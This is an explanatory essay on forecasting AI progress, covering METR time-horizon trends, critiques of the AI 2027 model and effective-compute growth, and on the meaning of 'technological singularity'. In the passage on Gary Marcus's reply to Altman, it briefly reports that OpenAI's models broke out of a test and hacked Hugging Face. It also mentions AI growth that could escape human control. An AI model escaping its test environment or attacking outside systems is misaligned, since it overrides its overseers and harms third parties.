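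Equal percentage increases in the horizon also do not reflect equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard 228 tasks were for 26 AI models and found that difficulty hardly rose with task length between two and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. In *General capability* (2026), Gregory Lewis objects more generally that no scale exists on which one extra unit always means the same gain in AI capability.

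A larger gap separates METR's tasks from ordinary work. In the November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also judged philosophical arguments worse than people did. But they are improving at such work. METR rated the best test designs "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and now rates those of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

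Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with data on how employees use AI inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

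Part of this gap may come from tasks being impossible or hopelessly vague rather than long. If one in five is, even a perfect model cannot succeed more than 80% of the time. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections he received. But a fixed share of them would lower the horizon without necessarily slowing its growth, and he also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations. Four months is a short period, and he had no comparable data from Anthropic. Still, anyone who uses METR's trend to forecast what AI will do in a workplace has to allow for a difference of this size.

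### Predictions of a plateau

Several forecasters have applied S-curves to AI. In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fitted a logistic curve to METR's data and placed its inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, on 6 June 2025. The curve fitted better than METR's exponential, though it had more adjustable constants. A more detailed version treated basic ability and reasoning as separate S-curves. In that version, basic ability had passed its inflection point soon after September 2024, reasoning would do so shortly, and capabilities would then level off.

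A logistic curve can at most double after its inflection point. If that point came in June 2025, when the best horizon was about two hours, the ceiling should have been around four hours. Horizons have not plateaued so far. Opus 4.5 exceeded four hours in November, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 in the month the paper came out, and GPT-6 Astra has since reached about 40. In June 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance.

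METR does not fit a logistic curve because small differences in the early data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. For the same reason, the failed forecast does not rule out a ceiling. It shows only that the horizons measured by early 2026 were not enough to estimate where one might be.

Some forecasts of a slowdown cannot be judged yet. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computation. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, but it could still slow in 2027. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) fitted logistic curves to the number of AI papers, the number of Internet users and the number of transistors in graphics processors, and predicted that the last two would approach saturation after 2035. The count of papers has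 the same defect as a count of patents.

### What keeps the trend going

A forecaster can also ask whether the causes of a trend are likely to continue. For AI, the main cause is growth in effective compute. If a company doubles its computers and a new training method halves the computation needed for the same result, its effective compute quadruples.

Genewein and colleagues estimate annual growth factors of 1.5 for chips, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten because each factor is uncertain. Some estimates of the gain from algorithms are as high as sixfold a year. The table shows how much total growth would slow if some of these inputs stopped growing.

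| What continues to grow | Effective compute after a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 11.25 times as much | 3.4 months |
| Investment and algorithms | 7.5 times | 4.1 months |
| Chips and algorithms | 4.5 times | 5.5 months |
| Algorithms only | 3 times | 7.6 months |

Investment is the factor whose growth is least likely to last. At 2.5-fold a year, it would grow about 9,500-fold in a decade, and companies would run out of money long before then. Chips and electricity could also limit growth. If factories can't make enough chips, more spending mostly raises their price, and chips are useless without power to run them. Better algorithms don't need more factories or power stations, but their progress may depend on large experiments, as the dispute over fixed computing power showed.

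Slower growth would still bring large changes. Genewein and colleagues calculate that even if investment stopped growing, the cost of computation for a fixed AI workload would fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

How effective compute translates into ability is less certain. Genewein and colleagues think exponential growth in effective compute could produce anything from linear to exponential growth in capability. The time horizon and effective compute both now grow about tenfold a year. If the horizon kept growing in proportion to effective compute and investment levelled off, the horizon's doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to just under six. But the similar growth rates could be a coincidence, and before 2024 the horizon grew much more slowly than tenfold a year.

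### The curve behind "AI 2027"

"AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research in 2027. One of the models behind that date extrapolated METR's time horizon trend to the point where AI could replace the best programmers. Many of the model's simulations used a faster-than-exponential curve, in which each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before. One of the model's authors had given such growth a 45% probability, before accounting for AI speeding up research.

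The forecast date depends largely on the choice of curve. In every row of the next table, an AI model starts with a horizon of one hour, and the first doubling takes four months.

| Each doubling takes | 8 hours | 64 hours | 1,024 hours | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 13 months | 31 months | 64 months | never |
| the same time | 12 months | 24 months | 40 months | never |
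| 10% less than the last | 11 months | 19 months | 26 months | 40 months |

After a year the three curves are almost indistinguishable, but their projected dates for when AI will handle 1,024-hour tasks (about half a working year) differ by more than three years.

The computational physicist titotal examined the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the main objections were that the faster-than-exponential curve had little empirical support and that the published description did not match the code. *The practical value of flawed models* reports that its author had also distrusted that curve and set the curve's probability to about zero when trying out the simulation, but had missed many of the other problems.

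Oddly, the date the curve predicts depends mainly on how long the first doubling takes and how fast the doubling times shrink, and hardly at all on what AI can do today. A comparison made during the debate started the model from horizons of four hours and 15 milliseconds. With the values in the last row of the table, the four-hour AI reaches 1,024 hours after 23 months. The 15-millisecond AI, whose horizon is about a millionth as long, gets there after 38 months, and both horizons become infinite after 40.

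AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* admits a few mistakes, for which the modellers offered titotal $500, but rejects most of the criticisms. The modellers explain that they would have thought such rapid acceleration much less likely if AI's starting horizon had been shorter. In effect, they chose the curve to suit the current horizon. This is a reasonable defence of their judgement, but it means that the simulation mostly repeats that judgement and adds little independent evidence. They also argue that publishing an imperfect model lets others see the reasoning and improve it, as titotal did.

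Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, offers a better argument for the shape of the curve. She doubts that many tasks are truly a year long. Debugging one error is hard to divide among several people, but a year-long software project consists largely of smaller tasks. An AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to handle a project of any size by dividing it up and keeping good records. A moderate improvement in ability would then have made its time horizon infinite. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. But the example shows that the time horizon could reach a finite-time singularity without anything in the AI becoming infinite.

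### Forecasts for the next year or two

The table scores forecasts that have a result, including two from early 2026. For the trends of Kwa and colleagues, it projects o3's horizon forward 18 months, to October 2026. Kwa and colleagues estimated a long-run doubling time of seven months. METR noted at the time that growth since 2024 might be closer to a doubling every three to five months, though it had only six data points for this.

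| Forecast | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, long-run trend | 11 hours by October 2026 | about 40 hours |
| The same, with the faster trend | 22 to 117 hours | about 40 hours |
| "AI 2027", horizon at 80% success | 4 hours at the end of 2025 | probably under 1 hour |
| "AI 2027", software repair test | 85% by August 2025 | 75% |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | about 40 hours |
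| Cotra, March 2026 | over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | about 40 hours |

Readers of *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) made the comparisons with "AI 2027" in August 2025, when GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes. The result for the end of 2025 assumes the gap between the two horizons was about as large for Opus 4.5 as for GPT-5. All results for late 2026 come from METR's new set of tasks, so a forecast that misses by a factor of two may not be badly wrong.

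Cotra's two forecasts seem to have erred in opposite directions. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours for the end of 2026, but she forecast 24, with a range of about 15 to 40, because growth might have sped up. Within two months, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the suite's 19 longest software tasks at least once, and she considered her forecast much too conservative. Her new guess of over 100 hours now looks too high, while her original range just about includes the result.

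In early 2025, Greenblatt also saw good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was little more than a quarter of that, but Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later. Forecasters who expected progress to speed up or slow down sharply have mostly been less accurate than those who extended the recent trend.

Two studies of other technologies support this kind of forecast. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, by Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues (2013), used cost data for 62 technologies to test which of six simple rules best predicted later costs from the data available at earlier dates. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, performed best. A generalised form of Moore's law, under which cost falls exponentially over time,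 did almost as well because production usually grew exponentially.

Farmer and François Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend, so each year's surprise has a lasting effect. In the simplest version, if σ is the typical size of a year's surprise and a forecaster estimates the trend from m years of data, the typical error after τ years is

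σ√(τ + τ²/m)

The first term under the square root comes from new random changes, and the second from error in estimating the trend. With ten years of data, the forecast error is about 1.05σ after one year, 1.5σ after two, 4.5σ after ten and 7.7σ after twenty. When Farmer and Lafond tested a refined version on 53 technologies, the errors were close to what the theory predicted.

Extrapolating simple trends has worked fairly well, and the method also shows how quickly its forecasts become less reliable. The evidence is weaker for AI, because these studies measured costs and METR's series goes back only to 2019. Technologies with long cost records are also probably the ones that succeeded, which makes progress look steadier than it is.

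### A date for a threshold

Kwa and colleagues predicted that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years, if their results applied to real work. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, AI's time horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) in mid-2027 if the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, or in early 2028 if it returns to seven months. It would reach a working year (2,000 hours) in mid-2028 at the faster rate, or in early 2030 at the slower one.

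If growth is exponential, even a large error in the estimate of today's horizon changes these dates fairly little. If the true horizon is shorter by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the threshold comes four months later at the fast pace, or eight at the slow one. Naam's factor of 33 would delay it by 18 months or almost three years. Disagreements about future growth matter more, and measuring current models cannot settle them.

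Predicting when a trend will cross a threshold also doesn't establish when a particular real-world change will happen. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extrapolates METR's trend to task lengths of a working day, week, month and year, and varies which AI models it includes to get a range of dates for each. It warns that these dates are not forecasts of when AI will replace a product, and that the ranges leave out uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks.

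The AI Futures Project now uses several trends at once. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, even the member of the group who expected this soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All the authors now expect it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development substantially.

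| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Linear trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's work that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Gains in research speed for each point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Exponential trend in how much AI helps staff, by their own account | mid-2028 |
| The group's own simulation, limited to runs that match current progress | February 2027 |

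The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put Anthropic five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario. So the scenario overestimated how fast time horizons would grow in 2025, but may have underestimated how much AI would speed up research in 2026.

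Several of the dates in the table depend on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic, so they don't independently confirm one another. Outsiders can't check much of the underlying evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The earliest date also relies only on simulation runs that match the fast progress, which are a small and unusual part of a model that had just underestimated it. Even the most aggressive version of the group's simulation had given less than a 4% chance of such fast progress by November 2026. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match slower progress in May, the predicted date moved later.

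A revision this large shows that the speed of progress surprised the group. It is not evidence that the new dates are right, since the "AI 2027" forecast had first moved later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, had changed his median from 2027 to 2028 by the time of *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*.

Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This is a much stronger claim, because an AI that can replace researchers at a software company may still be worse than the best lawyers or doctors.

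### After the threshold

The forecast about top experts depends mainly on what happens once AI can do the research, and past trends provide little evidence about that. The time horizon grew from minutes to a work week while people directed the research and companies rapidly increased their spending. If AI takes over the research, the trend seen up to 2026 could steepen through the feedback loop described earlier, or flatten if experiments or new chips become the bottleneck.

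Lifland and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Most of their simple extrapolations leave out the effect of further automation, so they use their simulation for the period after AI surpasses human researchers. The simulation has to assume how strongly better AI speeds up research, which METR considers the most uncertain quantity. More data on time horizons would not show how strong this effect is, because horizons can double every few months whether people or AI systems make the improvements.

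The effects of small differences in these assumptions also grow quickly. Suppose effective compute grows either 10-fold or 20-fold a year. The two cases differ by a factor of two after one year and 32 after five. Genewein and colleagues conclude that with exponential or hyperbolic growth, a mean or median forecast may be of little use for decisions. A government that plans only for the median date would be unprepared if the change came two years earlier, and might abandon useful precautions if it came ten years later.

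## Whether the singularity is a useful concept

"Singularity" can mean several things, and a government that wants to prepare for very fast technological change has to know which one to prepare for. A useful concept would pick out one of them, let people tell when it had happened, let them predict something they could not predict from the concept's parts alone, and help them decide what to do.

### Three senses of one word

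The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted discussions of the singularity into three schools, each with a core claim and a stronger one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date future inventions fairly precisely |
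| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about the world after such minds exist |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can create still smarter ones | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, until the process nears physical limits |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Someone who uses the historical trend in computer chips to describe the year 2099 assumes that the future will still be predictable, which the second school denies. They also assume that smarter machines will not speed up the trend, but the third school expects that they will.

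Any one of the three can be true while the other two are false. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades. That was accelerating change, but engineers could plan around it, and no machine was designing its own successor. There could be a limit to prediction without the other two if engineers built one machine far more intelligent than any person and never let it work on AI. Its effects on politics or science might be impossible to foresee, even if technology in general advanced no faster than before. If a company's AI improved itself a thousandfold but worked only on abstract mathematics, there would be an intelligence explosion, but most forecasts about housing, medicine and transport would still hold.

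Eden, who had edited a collection of essays on the singularity, tried to unite the different senses of the term in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016). Eden concluded that all careful accounts that predict a singularity by the middle of this century share the ideas of acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Discontinuity here means a turning point in history that people before it cannot see past.

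Requiring all three makes the concept more specific, but also less likely to apply. If someone gives acceleration a 60% chance, discontinuity a 60% chance given acceleration, and superintelligence a 60% chance given both, the chance of all three is about 22%. The combination also predicts nothing new unless the parts are connected, for instance because acceleration produces superintelligence, which then causes the break in history. That causal chain is the interesting claim, and people can dispute any link in it. Eden gives the example of the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity. Chaisson sees no reason to think the next step is more important, on the scale of the universe, than earlier increases in complexity.

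Even the combined definition covers two very different futures. In one, software becomes superintelligent and may threaten human existence. In the other, people merge with their technology and overcome disease and ageing. Eden thinks confusion between the two has caused much of the dispute. The definition also allows the change to take anything from a few hours to several decades.

Thorstad uses an earlier version of the definition, in which the accelerating growth of some quantity leads to a discontinuity. He then specifies the quantity (the general intelligence of self-improving machines) and the discontinuity (human fate comes to depend on those machines). His objections to the growth assumptions are easy to follow because he first defines the concept so narrowly.

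### The missing singular point

The most common objection to the word "singularity" is that an exponential curve has no singular point, and Walsh adds that on a logarithmic scale it is a straight line. Hutter shows that a change of scale can also create a singularity. In his example, the best possible chess program has an intelligence of 1, and actual programs improve steadily from 0 towards 1. If we instead measure intelligence I by 1/(1 − I), the same steady improvement goes to infinity when the programs become perfect. Anyone who claims there will be a singularity in intelligence therefore needs a reason to prefer one scale to another. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible in this example.

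In *The Singularity is Nonsense*, Tim Tyler objects that the word "singularity" suggests either that something becomes infinite or that it happens only once. He predicts that nobody will look back and name the date of the technological singularity. He expects machines to overtake us gradually, because human intelligence varies widely and machines are already far ahead of people at some tasks and far behind at others.

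In *Against The Singularity*, Tyler recommends the term "revolution" instead, as in the agricultural and industrial revolutions. But historians cannot give an exact date for the Industrial Revolution either, and the term is still useful, so the lack of a date is not enough to discredit a concept. The problem with "singularity" is that, unlike "revolution", it makes people expect a specific point in time.

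The economist Robin Hanson has used "singularity" for those earlier revolutions too, because each was a sharp break with previous growth. According to his figures, as quoted by Hutter, the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years in the farming era, and every 15 years since industrialization. If machine intelligence caused a similar break, Hanson thinks the economy could double every month or even every week. An advantage of this definition is that economists could check whether a singularity had happened, but two earlier jumps are very little evidence for a third. The definition is also far from what most people mean by the word, which involves building a superhuman mind.

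### A trilemma

A trilemma from 2023 offers a more general case for dropping the concept. "Technological singularity" must have a literal sense, a metaphorical sense or no sense at all, and each option is supposed to be bad for believers:

1. If the sense is literal, the singularity is a mathematical artefact that probably never occurs in nature.
2. If it is metaphorical, the data do not establish that a singularity is coming, because a logistic curve fits them as well as an exponential.
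3. If the term has no sense, claims that use it are meaningless.

The first step is right, but few believers in the singularity expect a literal infinity. One of the examples used to support that step also suggests a defence of the concept. In a simple formula, the speed of water circling a plughole is c/r, where r is the distance from the centre and c is a constant, so the formula gives an infinite speed at the centre. Real water never reaches infinite speed, but its behaviour does change in an important way near the point where the formula fails. It stops circling and goes down the drain.

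The second step is mistaken because the meaning of a concept is separate from the evidence for a prediction. Economists often cannot tell from the data whether there will be a recession next year, but "recession" is still a useful concept. The step also works only if the metaphorical sense requires exponential growth to continue, which is true of Kurzweil's version but not of Vinge's or Good's. A logistic curve with a ceiling far above human ability would be enough for either of those.

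As for the third option, a word can have several meanings without being meaningless. The first option of the trilemma applies to Solomonoff's endless doublings and the second to Kurzweil's trends, so no single option covers everything that people have called a singularity. The argument gives people who use the word a good reason to say which sense they mean, but it does not show that every sense is useless.

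### Models with a finite date

A formula that breaks down at some date can still be useful for the period before that date. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which it goes to infinity at a finite date. Kendiukhov knows that nothing real becomes infinite, but he prefers the strong definition because a quantity that goes to infinity passes every threshold, which avoids arguments about which threshold matters.

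In his model, AI improves exponentially while people design it. Once it reaches human level, it designs itself, and growth becomes hyperbolic (dA/dt = kA²). As an illustration, he measures AI by processor speed, assumes that it doubles every 18 months, and starts with people 100 times as capable as AI. AI then reaches human level after ten years and goes to infinity 2.2 years later.

Under the same equation, the exact threshold might not matter. AI becomes ten times as capable as people about 23 months after it matches them, and it passes every higher threshold, whether a hundred times human level or a billion, in the following 11 weeks. If growth stayed exponential at the original rate, each further tenfold gain would take five years, and the date of the "singularity" would depend almost entirely on the threshold. The strong definition is therefore a convenient approximation if growth is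 hyperbolic, but of little help otherwise. Kendiukhov admits that today's trend is not enough to determine whether growth will become hyperbolic, because the same exponential growth is consistent with many assumptions about what happens after AI takes over the design.

He also quotes a more cautious defence from Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who say that singularities in formulas "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". World population is a good test of this idea. Its growth did enter a new regime, but the change was a slowdown that began nearly sixty years before the date in the formula. So a finite date may show that a trend cannot continue, but it is poor evidence of when the trend will end or what will replace it.

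### A warning about models

*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a version of the essay that made the term popular, treats superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity, so the concept does not depend on a growth curve. Without superhuman intelligence, Vinge expected only more technical riches than people would ever properly absorb. Our models of the future assume that people make the discoveries and the important decisions, so those models would fail if something more intelligent took over.

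Tyler replies that a broken model is a problem with the model, not an event in the world. That is true, but it doesn't refute Vinge's warning. A pension fund, for example, assumes that most adults will work for about forty years and that their wages will pay for the retired. If machines did most of the work, the fund's managers would need a different model, and knowing this in advance would help them.

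Tyler also argues that the limit to prediction recedes as we approach it. He says that the distant future has always been obscure, and that better data and bigger computers are improving forecasts. But the limit could also move closer. If technology began to change five times as fast, forecast errors that now take ten years to build up would take two. The warning then becomes a claim about how far ahead people can predict, which they can test by tracking the accuracy of their forecasts.

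The strong claim that nothing will be predictable is much less plausible. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. But a spectator who cannot guess a single move can still predict that the better player will win. Similarly, people might foresee some results of superhuman intelligence without understanding how it achieves them. If they could foresee nothing, they would have no reason to choose one precaution over another.

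Vinge named some symptoms of an approaching singularity. Automation would replace higher and higher levels of work until technological unemployment finally became real, and even the most radical ideas would quickly become commonplace. If no singularity was coming, he said, people would see hardware improvements level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed to continue them.

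Twenty years later, Edge (2013) published an essay that concluded, "It's just not happening. All the symptoms are absent." That was reasonable at the time, but it has not held up well. Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led about a quarter of the company's research and development work in August 2026, which is automation of high-level work. Even so, these symptoms can appear without Vinge's singularity. Ideas spread faster after the invention of the Internet, and ordinary software can put skilled people out of work without being superhuman.

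### An argument with premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, also distinguishes several senses. In the loose sense, ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. He uses a moderate sense, in which machines design more intelligent machines as Good described, whether or not anything becomes infinite, and gives an argument for it:

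1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise applies only if nothing stops intelligent beings from using their abilities to create more intelligent ones. For example, a war might stop them, or they might decide the project was too dangerous.

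The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that more intelligent designers can produce proportionately more intelligent designs. The thesis could fail if each generation gained less than the one before, or if intelligence had little to do with skill at design.

Laying out the premises shows where people disagree. Thorstad's objections to accelerating growth, for example, apply to the third premise. In 2016, Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that a system that learns a task well could also improve how it learns. His evidence was that people had made all the improvements to deep learning. AI systems now do part of that work, so this evidence is out of date, but his doubt about how quickly such improvements can come still applies.

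In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers says he wanted anyone who rejects his argument's conclusion to say which premise is wrong. He considers this partly successful. Of 26 commentaries, seven were thoroughly sceptical, and only three of those dealt with the premises in detail.

Chalmers also restates the argument without assuming that intelligence is a single quantity. This version requires an ability, G, that amplifies itself, so that people or systems with more of it can create systems with still more. It also requires that we can create systems with more of G than we have, and that G is correlated with another ability, H, that we care about. For example, G might be skill at programming and H some kind of reasoning. If G explodes, H explodes too, but only as long as the two stay correlated. Chalmers finds the correlation more plausible if H is the ability to do science than if it is the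 ability to be happy.

This version is more useful than a general claim that "intelligence" will explode, because researchers can check, for instance, whether models that get better at AI research also get better at medicine or at persuading people. But both versions can be stated without the word "singularity". Chalmers uses it as a name for the process, which could equally be called an "intelligence explosion", the term Tyler prefers.

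### Who would notice

Whether anyone could tell that a singularity had happened depends partly on whether they were inside or outside it. Hutter imagines a society of intelligent programs inside a computer that keeps getting faster, and compares what the programs would experience with what people outside would experience.

If the programs and their virtual surroundings speed up equally, the programs notice no change unless they look out at our world, which seems to get slower and slower. People outside see the society speed up. When it runs a thousand times as fast as ours, a year of its history takes less than nine hours. People could record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall almost three years further behind every day.

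Hutter thinks the recordings would eventually look like noise, because efficient programs compress their information, and perfectly compressed information looks random to anyone who does not know how to decode it. People outside might measure the computer's heat and power consumption without being able to tell whether its inhabitants were brilliant. He asks whether an intelligence explosion has really happened if neither the inhabitants nor the people outside experience one.

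The thought experiment is extreme, but it shows that most definitions don't specify who must find change "too fast to understand." A company's researchers may understand a new AI system months before regulators do, and the public may never understand it. Each group could give a different date for when it stopped understanding.

Hutter also separates two kinds of explosion. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes an ever better computer, and people can watch from a safe distance. In an outward explosion, the computers consume more and more matter, so people have to compete with them for resources and probably lose. Growth could be equally fast in both cases, so a definition based only on speed omits the difference that would matter most to the people outside.

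### Two claims in 2026

In late July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity." *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026) describes the singularity as a threshold at which AI can improve itself, leading to rapid progress that may be hard to control. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he said on another podcast, released on 6 December, that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity".

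People cannot be on the eve of something they were already in four months earlier, unless the word has changed its meaning. In December, Altman said people had not yet reached "full" recursive self-improvement. Perhaps he meant in July that AI had begun to help improve itself, and in December that it still needed people to do so. Both statements could then be true, but listeners would have to guess that he meant different things. Sanders points out that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold.

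The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that none of the executives who use the word had defined it. He then tested the July claim against several definitions:

- **Technology beyond human control:** people can still switch AI off. In the week before Altman's remark, OpenAI had revealed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Marcus replied that a person had started that test, and that ordinary safeguards would have prevented the attack.
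- **People merging with AI:** this is Kurzweil's version, and brain implants are nowhere near it.
- **A future that nobody can foresee:** Marcus did not think we had reached that point.
- **Machines far beyond any human:** of ten tasks that he thinks AI as good as the best people should manage, current systems could do at most two.

The reply is effective because it addresses each definition separately, but the tests differ in quality. Being able to switch AI off is different from being willing to, and Marcus says greed is the main reason people do not switch it off. The count of two tasks describes the models of mid-2026 and may soon be out of date. He also mentions companies that are rehiring staff after replacing them with AI, but this is evidence about how well AI does those jobs, not how much it speeds up AI research.

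His list has no separate test for the sense ABC News gave, in which AI improves itself. Altman would have had to name a measure and a threshold to settle that claim. Suppose he had meant that AI was making AI research at least 1.5 times as fast. The AI Futures Project later inferred a factor of 1.7 for Anthropic from METR's October assessment, so the claim would probably have been true of at least one company by the autumn. If he had meant twice as fast, the same evidence would have counted against him. If he had meant that AI was making each improvement arrive sooner than the last, nobody outside the companies had the data to check.

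The limit to prediction can also be tested, and the results for 2026 are mixed. Cotra's January forecast of AI's time horizon just about held, but AI research sped up more than the AI Futures Project's simulation had suggested was likely. Forecasters were evidently becoming less able to predict some things but not others, so no single date could mark the point where prediction fails.

### Measurable substitutes

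Three measures could take over much of the work that people want "singularity" to do.

| Measure | Recent value | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI research compared with its past rate | about twice as fast at Anthropic in October 2026 | how capable the AI is, and what happens outside the laboratory |
| Growth rate of the economy | output doubles about every 15 years in the industrial era | benefits without a price, and dangers that have not yet done any harm |
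| Length of task that AI completes half the time | about 40 hours in November 2026 | physical work, and tasks whose results are hard to score |

Research speed is the measure closest to Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, but a single high figure could instead reflect a one-time speedup or more staff and computers.

Economic growth has the longest record and covers everything that people buy. Kendiukhov mentions that the economist William Nordhaus used economic data to test whether a singularity, meaning a large acceleration in growth, was coming, and that the results suggested it was not near. But growth may lag behind technology because companies need time to put it to use, and it can even mislead. Altman expects AI to make things so cheap that economic output may fall while life gets much better. For example, if a cure for the common cold cost a few pennies, spending on tissues and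 cold medicine would disappear from the figures even though people would be better off.

Task length is the easiest of the three to compare between models. But a company can have an AI that works alone for a week and still not let it do research, and a longer time horizon does not show whether people understand or control the result.

More precise names can help even without a number. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates explosions by what has to improve. In a software explosion, better software alone keeps progress accelerating. An AI-technology explosion also needs better chip designs, and a full-stack explosion needs AI to improve chip production as well. A full-stack explosion would probably start last and move most slowly. A government that controls the supply of chip-making equipment could slow it down, but the same policy might do little against a software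 explosion, which runs on existing computers.

### What the word does to decisions

Thorstad writes that the idea of a singularity has helped move charitable giving from global health towards preventing disasters from self-improving AI. He also cites a panel of AI researchers who complained that discussion of extreme outcomes was drawing attention away from the many other opportunities and problems that AI creates.

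Chalmers thinks that even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it, which would still leave thousands to think about the Internet and millions about the environment. This is a modest request, and a reasonable one if the hundred people know what they are looking for. But a 1% chance alone would not justify moving large sums of money from a proven health programme, because we would also need to know whether the money would make any difference.

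Much of the planning for AI does not depend on whether a singularity is coming. Walsh doubts that it is, but still wants governments to prepare for AI's effects on work and war, since even limited AI could change both. Other precautions depend on which sense of "singularity" is meant. If change is merely accelerating, a parliament could review its technology laws every year instead of every ten. If forecasts are becoming less reliable, it should avoid commitments that are hard to reverse, such as a thirty-year training scheme for a single profession.

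An intelligence explosion would call for rules on AI research itself. In December, Altman said governments would need to limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people, so that people can still understand it and predict the future. He also wanted limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself. Inspectors could enforce a rule that a company must stop and report when automated research passes a stated speed, provided the company has to let them measure that speed. A ban on "entering the singularity" would be unenforceable because inspectors would not know what to inspect.
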